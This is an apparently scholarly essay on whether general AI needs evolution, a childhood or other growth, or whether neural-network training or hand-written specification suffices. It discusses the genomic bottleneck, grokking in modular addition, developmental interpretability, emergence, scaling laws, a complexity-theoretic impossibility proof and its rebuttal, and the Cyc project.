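In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the wiring an animal is born with and not from a clever learning algorithm. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. But the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least a thousand connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A full list would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, so the genome must instead contain rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps, because a short set of rules has no room for details that are useful only once.

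Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They took a network with about 600,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and trained a smaller network to serve as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. It had 322 times fewer weights than the large network, but the connections it produced let the large network read 94% of digits correctly before any further training. Ordinary training from a random start reached 98%.

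This gave the large network a head start but didn't make it a better learner. On a harder task with colour photographs, a network that began with a compressed genome improved at the same rate as one that had reached the same score by training. Starting with a genome for digits slightly slowed a network's learning when the new task was recognising clothes. Transfer worked better when the researchers passed on only the first two layers of the photograph network, which helped a new network read house numbers. The experiment supports Zador's claim that short rules can encode a lot of ability, but only modestly supports his hope that they encode a general ability to learn. The researchers also found their genomes with the usual automatic training procedure, without generations of selection, so at least for these small tasks, evolution isn't the only way to produce such rules.

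Zador's arithmetic puts a limit on how much a machine would have to inherit. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a newborn's genetic inheritance is less than 1% of that size. (This figure leaves out the living cell needed to read the genome.) But a short result can take a long search, just as a ten-character password can be very hard to guess. The size of the genome therefore doesn't settle how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search, a quantity that matters a great deal for forecasts.

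Zador goes further and says that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that scaling up existing methods seemed unlikely to change this. That forecast now looks wrong for both language and reasoning.

### What childhood and culture add

The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, starts from how much support human children need. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age 7, but children in foraging societies don't support themselves until at least 15. At age 4, a resting child's brain uses more than 60% of the body's calories, compared with about 20% in an adult. Gopnik thinks the benefit of this long, energy-intensive childhood is that it gives children time to explore.

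Any learner has to divide its time between exploring and exploiting. Someone choosing a restaurant can go back to an old favourite or try a new place, which may be worse but will teach them something. The same choice arises with ideas. A learner who makes only small changes to a theory, keeping each one that helps, may end up with a version that is better than any similar theory but much worse than a very different one. Programmers avoid this with simulated annealing, which begins with large random jumps and gradually makes them smaller. Gopnik suggests that childhood is the early phase with the large jumps, which children can risk because adults feed and protect them.

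Across birds, mammals and insects, species with longer childhoods tend to have relatively larger brains and to rely more on learning. Gopnik acknowledges that a large brain might simply take longer to grow. The evidence from children's behaviour is also mixed. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites Meder and colleagues, who found that random exploration declines between ages 4 and 9, but also Pelz and Kidd, who found that older children explore more broadly while younger ones tend to repeat themselves.

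If Gopnik is right, a machine may need an exploratory phase. This is easy to accept because her model for childhood, simulated annealing, is a method that computers already use. The method requires a certain number of steps, but no particular amount of time for each step.

Other researchers think a long childhood is mainly for learning from people. Gopnik cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who suggests that children needed social understanding to deal with several carers, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who suggests that they needed time to acquire skills such as hunting. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could work all this out by thinking. Each generation copies its elders and makes small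 improvements.

Culture is the strongest part of the developmental case because it explains something that brains alone cannot. In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel passes on an observation by the researcher Quintin Pope that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. On this account, people spent the intervening time building a culture that could accumulate knowledge.

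Roboticists have tried to build child machines. In the 1990s Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Cog, a humanoid torso that they hoped would learn by handling objects and interacting with people. European researchers later built iCub, a robot the size of a small child. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan put a robot dog on a baby's play mat and programmed it to prefer actions whose results it was getting better at predicting. It began with random movements, then concentrated on particular activities, such as biting or hitting the toys, and stopped each as it became predictable. Such robots are useful models of how infants might learn, but none has come close to general intelligence. A robot that learns only in the real world also can't gather experience faster than real time.

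### From chemistry to cognition

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, begin the history earlier, before nervous systems existed. Every person starts as a single egg cell, and embryologists find no step at which chemistry suddenly becomes a mind. Pezzulo and Levin think that a general way of solving problems evolved, and that living things used it first for metabolism, then for building bodies, and later for movement and language. Their evidence includes a study in which experimenters grew eyes on the tails of tadpoles. Tadpoles did not evolve to have eyes there, and the eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain, yet the tadpoles can learn by sight.

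They extract five principles from this history and compare each with current machines.

| Principle | In living things | What most machines lack |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Organisms pursue their own goals and maintain themselves from the start | People supply the data, tasks and rewards, and most learning is passive |
| Self-assembly | Bodies and minds grow from cells that solve problems of their own | A central program runs on passive hardware, and new skills rarely build on old ones |
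| Continuous rebuilding | Organisms replace their parts and reinterpret memories while keeping their abilities | Designers fix the architecture and the scoring, and new training can erase old skills |
| Use of physical constraints | Bodies let physics do some of the work, as when gravity swings a walking leg | Few designs exploit energy limits or physical laws |
| Pervasive signalling | Goals of the whole body guide its cells, so a tail grafted to a salamander's flank slowly becomes a limb | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed, with little control from higher-level goals |

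Pezzulo and Levin accept that some AI systems already solve problems flexibly, and they don't say that a machine must have all five principles. They call autonomy a precondition for intelligence in organisms "but not necessarily in artificial systems". Their main criticism is that machines are flexible within tasks people set but much worse at finding new problems and goals for themselves, though they note that this is changing as developers add self-play and other kinds of active learning. The paper is a good source of design ideas, but it reports no experiment in which adding one of the principles made a machine more intelligent. Levin's laboratory receives research funding from a company that works on bio-inspired AI.

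### Hurrying experience

The best-known statement of the idea that experience cannot be sped up comes from Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people spend years raising software creatures in a virtual world. Ana, one of the people raising them, concludes that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create. The blog essay *On Incompressibility* sums up the novella's thesis as "experience is algorithmically incompressible". According to a listener's notes, *Life experience is incompressible*, Chiang also told a Santa Fe Institute working group that there are no shortcuts, and that dealing with unintelligent things cannot replace dealing with intelligent ones.

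In computer science, data are incompressible if no program shorter than the data can print them. A computer can still copy them as fast as any other data. Similarly, finding the result of one of Bedau's weakly emergent systems may require running every step, but a faster computer finishes sooner. Learners also don't need to keep a complete record of their experience. Most people have only a hazy memory of being six. Patel calculates that one version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, can store only about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) of its training text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection".

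Simulation is the most direct way to save time. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube by giving its control program roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. The program then worked on a real hand, though it failed on about four in five of the hardest scrambles. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward), doubts that simulation is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. That is a good reason for a machine to keep learning after it leaves the simulator, but it could still do much of its early learning there. Chiang's point about intelligent company is harder to answer, because human teachers work at human speed. Language models can now interact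 with a machine much faster than people can, but nobody has shown that they are an adequate substitute for parents.

Many learners can also work in parallel. In Ashby's example, testing all thousand switches at once cuts the time from 500 seconds to about one, because each switch is independent of the others. Parallel work helps less when one lesson depends on another or when results are slow to arrive. Patel gives the example of founding a company, which may pay off only after ten years. Sutton answers that a learner can predict the eventual outcome and treat any improvement in the predicted outcome as a reward, much as a chess player learns from capturing a piece before the game ends. This lets it learn along the way, although it still needs real outcomes to check its predictions.

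Copying a mind saves the most time. Sutton points out that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, while a digital mind could do so once and pass on what it learned. He thinks this would matter much more than learning from people. In Chiang's novella, too, owners can duplicate a creature that has already lived through its twenty years. Even if the first such mind took twenty years to develop, copying it could take minutes.

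### Mortal computation

Children have to start again because of how brains store what they learn. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes a distinction that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew in 2022. On an ordinary computer, the same weights run on any copy of the hardware, so the knowledge in them is "immortal". Hinton imagined cheap, low-power hardware in which every unit differs slightly and learns to use its own quirks. One unit's weights would be useless in any other, so its computation would be "mortal: it dies with the hardware". Brains have the same limitation. Copying the strengths of a violinist's neural connections into another brain would not transfer her skill, because the other brain has different neurons.

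Digital models can directly share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each study different data and work out how their weights should change. All of them can then apply the average change, so each copy benefits from what the others studied. A teacher's sentence conveys perhaps a hundred bits, while one exchange between copies of a model with 70 billion weights conveys 70 billion adjustments. Hinton has since argued that this gives digital intelligence a large advantage over ours.

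Sharing knowledge between copies of a digital mind can be risky once the copies have learned different things. Sutton imagines such a mind sending out copies to study different subjects and then merging what they learned. He warns that the additions could contain something like a virus, or change the original so much that you could "lose your mind this way".

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may need software that is inseparable from its hardware, and points to the practical advantages of this design, given problems such as climate change. Saving energy is a good reason to build such machines, but it doesn't show that a machine with separable software would be less intelligent. Having to repeat childhood in every generation seems to be a drawback of tying software to hardware rather than a requirement of intelligence.

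### Learning efficiency

Children do learn from far less language than language models. Recordings of families suggest that a child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Most leading developers don't publish figures for their newest models.

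In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, which lean heavily on grammar, the best entries in the first year outperformed some models that had trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to difficult, but this mostly didn't help. The comparison with children is imperfect, because the models could train on the same text many times, and none could do what a 12-year-old can. Still, the results suggest that grammar takes much less text to learn than everything else a large model learns.

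In another experiment, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said. The network matched a word to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. However, because it was given transcripts, the network didn't have to pick out words from sound, and matching nouns to pictures is a small part of learning a language.

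Part of the remaining gap may come from evolution. Zador points out that an animal's abilities come from two nested processes, evolution over generations and learning within a lifetime, and that a network's training has to replace both. Comparing that whole training with a single childhood is therefore unfair. Children also see, touch and act, though Helen Keller's education suggests that nobody needs all the senses.

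Needing a lot of data is a weakness, but it doesn't prevent a machine from being generally intelligent. A model that needs a million years' worth of reading, and gets through it in months, still has whatever abilities it learned. The weakness matters most where data are scarce, as in a new job or a new science.

### Inheriting a history through text

A defender of the developmental view can reply that language models still depend on human history, because their training text comes from people with evolved brains and records thousands of years of culture. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim. If relying on human history is enough, a machine doesn't need an evolution and a childhood of its own.

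Sutton thinks borrowing isn't enough, because it gives language models the record of human intelligence without the capacity that produced it. In the 2025 interview he told Patel that the models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He said they have no goal beyond predicting text and don't change when something unexpected happens. He denied that infants learn by imitation, since nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. When Patel raised Henrich's seal hunters, Sutton accepted the account but called culture a small addition to trial and error.

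Karpathy disagreed with part of this a few weeks later. He argued that animals don't learn everything from experience, because a zebra can run within minutes of birth. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate text instead, which he calls "crappy evolution". He says the result is more like a ghost than an animal. Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, while training on text supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that training on text does both, because a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for spotting patterns and solving problems, including the ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt.

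*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* observes that Sutton and Patel were partly talking past each other, because Sutton had infants in mind and Patel had science and engineering. Patel's examples are more relevant to AGI, which concerns intellectual work. If advanced mathematics required first having the abilities of a squirrel, Claude could not have contributed what it did to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

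Developers have also added some of what Sutton found missing. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes a major new stage of training in which models attempt problems in mathematics and programming and a program checks their answers. The models develop strategies such as breaking a problem into steps. They are learning from consequences, but only where a program can check the result. Patel returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast and compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and their successors to learn as Sutton recommends.

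Sutton's objection is strongest for learning on the job. A new employee gradually learns what clients like and how the company works, and Sutton thinks there are too many such details, and they are too specific to the workplace, for anyone to teach in advance. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game as it plays, but its scores depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep. The results are stronger evidence about learning within a game than about learning over months.

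Karpathy has suggested research that would help to separate the record of what people wrote from the capacity to learn and reason. He thinks models rely too much on what they remember, and he wants to remove much of their knowledge while keeping the "cognitive core", the procedures for solving problems. If a model could still learn and reason well after forgetting most of what people wrote, it would have inherited more than that record.

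## The view that training a neural network is growth enough

If training on text can stand in for evolution, as Karpathy suggests, perhaps a mind needs no other kind of growth. Many machine-learning researchers think so. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes a favourite remark of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the process to gardening, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Similarly, AI developers choose the network's general design, the kind of data and the training procedure, but the mechanisms that solve problems form without anyone designing them.

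### How training works

A language model starts as a design and a set of random numbers. The main stage of its training goes like this.

1. Engineers choose an architecture, which fixes the arithmetic the network does and how many weights it has, but not their values. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. Components called attention heads let each token draw on earlier ones, and layers of artificial neurons process the result.
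2. A program gives the weights random values, so the network's first predictions are little better than guesses.
3. The network reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
4. The program looks up the token that did come next and calculates the loss, a measure of error equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and 50% gives 0.7.
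5. For each weight, the program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 2 with a slope of 3 becomes 1.97. This is gradient descent.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 over the rest of the text, which may run to trillions of tokens.

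Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, including the stage Karpathy described in which a program checks the model's answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and gradient descent makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Developers need a way to recognise a right answer, but they don't have to supply the reasoning that leads to it.

So people don't write the grammar, facts and methods that the weights come to contain. (Whether the finished system does what its makers intended is a separate matter.)

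Supporters of this view sometimes appeal to universal approximation theorems, which prove that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reject this as an argument for AGI. They are right to, because the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent might never find them. The clearest evidence of what gradient descent does find comes from networks small enough to analyze in detail.

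### How one ability forms

On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do the same kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no hint that 6 comes after 5.

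The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen, so it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen sums did not visibly improve for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

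1. It converts the numbers a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five different values of w, adds up the scores with suitable weightings, and picks the answer with the highest total.

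With only one value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1 for every w. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 when w is 14 times 2π/113 but −0.99 when w is 35 times 2π/113, so using both values separates it from the right answer.

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's calculation. Without the five frequencies (the values of w), the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed almost everything except those frequencies from its output, the loss fell by 70%.

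They also found that the network had changed gradually, even though its score jumped. The trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, but accuracy on new sums was still poor then because the memorised answers interfered. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, and the trigonometric method works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers and accuracy rose sharply. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

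Later work helps to explain why gradient descent finds this method. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler two-layer network and proved that frequencies compete within each neuron, where the one with the most favourable random start grows exponentially faster than the rest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the dominance of such frequencies to statistical patterns in the training sums. So chance decides which frequencies win, but the problem favours a solution of this type. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures also uses the trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple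 networks use every available frequency while transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit.

This is a small but complete example of what supporters mean by growth. Nobody wrote the trigonometric method, no training example described it, and it works on new cases. It also counts against Roli and colleagues' claim that a program can't go beyond the categories its makers gave it. The makers supplied 113 unrelated symbols, and training arranged them in circles. The circles were implicit in the sums, but no more than they are implicit in what a child is shown when learning to tell the time.

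The example doesn't show that large models' abilities are this tidy. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one tiny network, and they couldn't have used their measurements to predict when the jump would come.

### An embryology of networks

Researchers in a newer field, developmental interpretability, study how such structures form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the study of a finished network to anatomy and the newer field to embryology.

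Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) take the comparison almost literally in *Embryology of a Language Model*. In a previously studied language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, they measured how each head was involved in predicting particular tokens. They then drew a map that places tokens close together if they involve the heads in similar ways. Early in training, the map was a thin streak with little order. By the end, it looked like a striped snake, with word endings, numbers and brackets in different places.

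The snake thickened as the model formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. Once "the cat" has appeared, for example, a later "the" makes the model more likely to predict "cat". The map also showed a previously unnoticed "fin" of spaces and line breaks, which Wang and colleagues link to a mechanism for counting spaces. Three more models with different random starts developed in very similar ways. Wang and colleagues relied only on large features that they could confirm in the original measurements, because maps that squeeze 16 dimensions into so few can mislead.

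Similar methods work on somewhat larger models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) track when individual features, such as one that detects irregular plural nouns, appear, persist or vanish. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) finds that most of these changes happen in the first 7% of training in two Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. According to *Logic Before Language* (2026), language models acquire skills in broadly the same order across random starts, model families and mixtures of training text.

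This regularity is a good reason to take the word "growth" seriously, since similar conditions lead through similar stages to similar structures that nobody planned. But a network still differs greatly from an embryo, because it doesn't build or maintain itself, and an outside program adjusts its weights. The field is also young, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes among its open questions which stages come before a given mechanism forms.

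### Are new abilities sudden?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

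Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>20</sup>. Its score is about 1% when p is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that smoother measures, such as the probability of each token, follow a predictable curve in these cases.

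Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits many of the reported jumps, but some abilities do arrive suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models that differed only in their random start. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The odds of success shifted gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see an apparent breakthrough. The two groups remained even with smooth measures.

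In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million weights learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive snapshots of the model. At the same point, some attention heads went from spreading their attention roughly evenly to focusing on the tokens that mattered for copying. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the later attention patterns into the earlier snapshot, it gained most of the missing ability. Pythia's later snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a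 change of this kind can take less than 1% of training.

### What would count as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should look for emergence in a network's internal organisation rather than in sudden jumps. In physics, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole becomes possible. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules. An emergent ability in a network would likewise need a simpler internal organisation that let researchers predict the network's behaviour without tracking every weight. Signs of this include compressed internal representations, a new "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and success on tasks unlike those in training.

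Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. They call a crystal a "knowledge-out" system because its properties come from simple, nearly identical parts that interact in simple ways. Brains and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take much of their structure from a complex environment. If training merely programs an ability into a network piece by piece, they would not call the ability emergent, however suddenly it appears. Ordinary software can also start working suddenly, when a programmer adds the last missing part.

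The clock-arithmetic network seems to pass their test. Five frequencies replace a table of 12,769 answers, and they predict what the network does. The evidence for language models is weaker. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Another study found that this representation, which looks like a compact model of the game, amounted to a large collection of rules of thumb.

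Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergent intelligence" for a still more demanding ability, solving many problems quickly with a few adaptable ideas and little energy. In 2025 they thought that language models had at best emergent capabilities, like a vast set of calculators, whereas a good mathematician works by analogy. Such efficiency is admirable, and its absence helps to explain why models need so much data. But AGI concerns the range of work a machine can do, so an inefficient machine could still qualify. The comparison with calculators is also hard to maintain after Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

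### How far developers can predict abilities

Developers can predict a model's loss fairly well. A common formula, or scaling law, is

L = ε + ζ/p<sup>ι</sup> + η/d<sup>κ</sup>

Here L is the loss, p is the number of weights and d is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models, and ε is the part of the loss that would remain however much the model or the data grew. If ι were 0.3, doubling the number of weights would shrink the middle term by about 19%.

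Predicting what a model will be able to do is much harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about predicting the loss. They show that a scaling law holds even for models with as few as 4 million weights, but only if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings. They could not see the law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but it was accurate when they tried 256. They also rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This suggests that abilities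 depend on the loss in a regular way, though it may be hard to know which abilities a given loss will bring until someone trains a model that reaches it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, however, that later stages of training can make models that used similar amounts of computing perform very differently.

The abilities of trained networks therefore resemble Bedau's weak emergence. They follow from the architecture, the data, the training procedure and the random initialization, but developers often have to run the training to find out what they are. Bedau's definition also requires that there be no quicker way to find out, and nobody has shown this for trained networks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes several methods for forecasting abilities and calls reliable prediction an unsolved challenge, which a better theory might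 still solve.

### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

Some critics argue that training can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept, unlike Penrose, that thinking is computation. But they claim to prove that finding the right program by learning from data is intractable.

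They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and the data contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program within a given length limit that responds like a person.

The standard for success is low. If people might respond to a situation in 10 out of 1,000 possible ways, a random choice looks human 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Its margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of their length, such as 1/n<sup>3</sup> for a description n symbols long. Her method also doesn't have to work every time.

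The proof connects this task to a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a source of examples, each a string of binary digits labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that worked, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. On standard assumptions in computer science, the time any method needs to solve that problem grows faster than any fixed power of n.

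van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of inevitable AGI in the foreseeable future are false, and that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" at best. Impressive results today don't change their minds, because they expect performance to stop improving as situations become more complex.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on these other sources, so it needn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if her method works on every such source, and computer scientists already knew that no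 efficient method can learn everything. For example, a cryptographic function can produce labels that are easy to generate but practically impossible to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

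Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow grammar. A network's architecture can also suit certain kinds of structure, as convolutional networks suit images. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn.

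They might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones such as encryption. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and a learner that could see the written steps would have an easier task. If the data left out the steps or a secret key, learning might be impossible, but we could conclude little from that about human intelligence.

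Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the proof as it stands. The reply doesn't show that human-like behaviour can be learned, and he doesn't say it does. Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, whereas an AGI has to do the work people do, possibly in quite different ways.

### What current models show

The best evidence that training is enough comes from GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and Claude's part in the Riemann proof. Neither model had a living body or a childhood, though both drew on human history through their training text.

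Researchers disagree about whether such models reason as people do. De Varda and colleagues compared people with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on seven tasks. The number of tokens the models wrote predicted how long people took, which the researchers interpreted as strong alignment between models and people. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the correlation doesn't show a common cause. The disagreement matters for using models to study the mind, but much less for AGI, since a machine can reach the same answers in a different way.

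A more serious weakness is how models learn after their main training. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* points out that networks trained by gradient descent typically need thousands of exposures to learn a pattern and tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. People can learn from a single instruction and keep what they already knew. Models can now do something similar within a conversation or a game, but their weights don't change, so what they learn is lost unless they or their developers save it. A better training procedure might fix this, and that would still be growth by training. But if a model had to keep changing its weights for as long as it is in use, training would look more like the lifelong learning that Sutton recommends.

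## The view that a mind can be designed from a specification

Before large neural networks worked well, most AI researchers hoped to write the contents of a mind themselves. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation, showed that a computer's binary digits could stand for anything, including features of the world, and that a program could apply rules to those symbols. They believed that thinking consists of using facts and rules. If so, engineers can specify the mechanism of a mind by writing them down, an approach called symbolic AI.

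Early programs did well in miniature worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI project at MIT, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *What Computers Still Can't Do*, by the philosopher Dreyfus (1992), says the trouble began when researchers tried to write programs that could understand children's stories. The programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it.

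### Cyc

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense in a project called Cyc, which became the largest trial of symbolic AI. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some typical entries: you have to be awake to eat; you can't remember events that haven't happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Encyclopedias leave out facts that every reader knows, yet readers need those facts all the time. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. With "advocated" in place of "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat thought statistics about which words occur together could never settle such cases.

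Lenat also thought that a learner can only add knowledge close to what it already has. Turing had hoped for a child machine with many blank sheets, but Lenat wanted to put about a million entries into Cyc by hand first. From the mid-1990s, Cyc would acquire the rest by reading and machine learning.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how the entries work. "People love their children" becomes

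(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, if a person x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. A program can work out the answer like this.

1. It assumes that the person is not smiling.
2. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
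3. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person saw it happen.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and happy people smile. So the person is smiling.
5. This contradicts the assumption in step 1, so the program rejects the assumption and answers yes.

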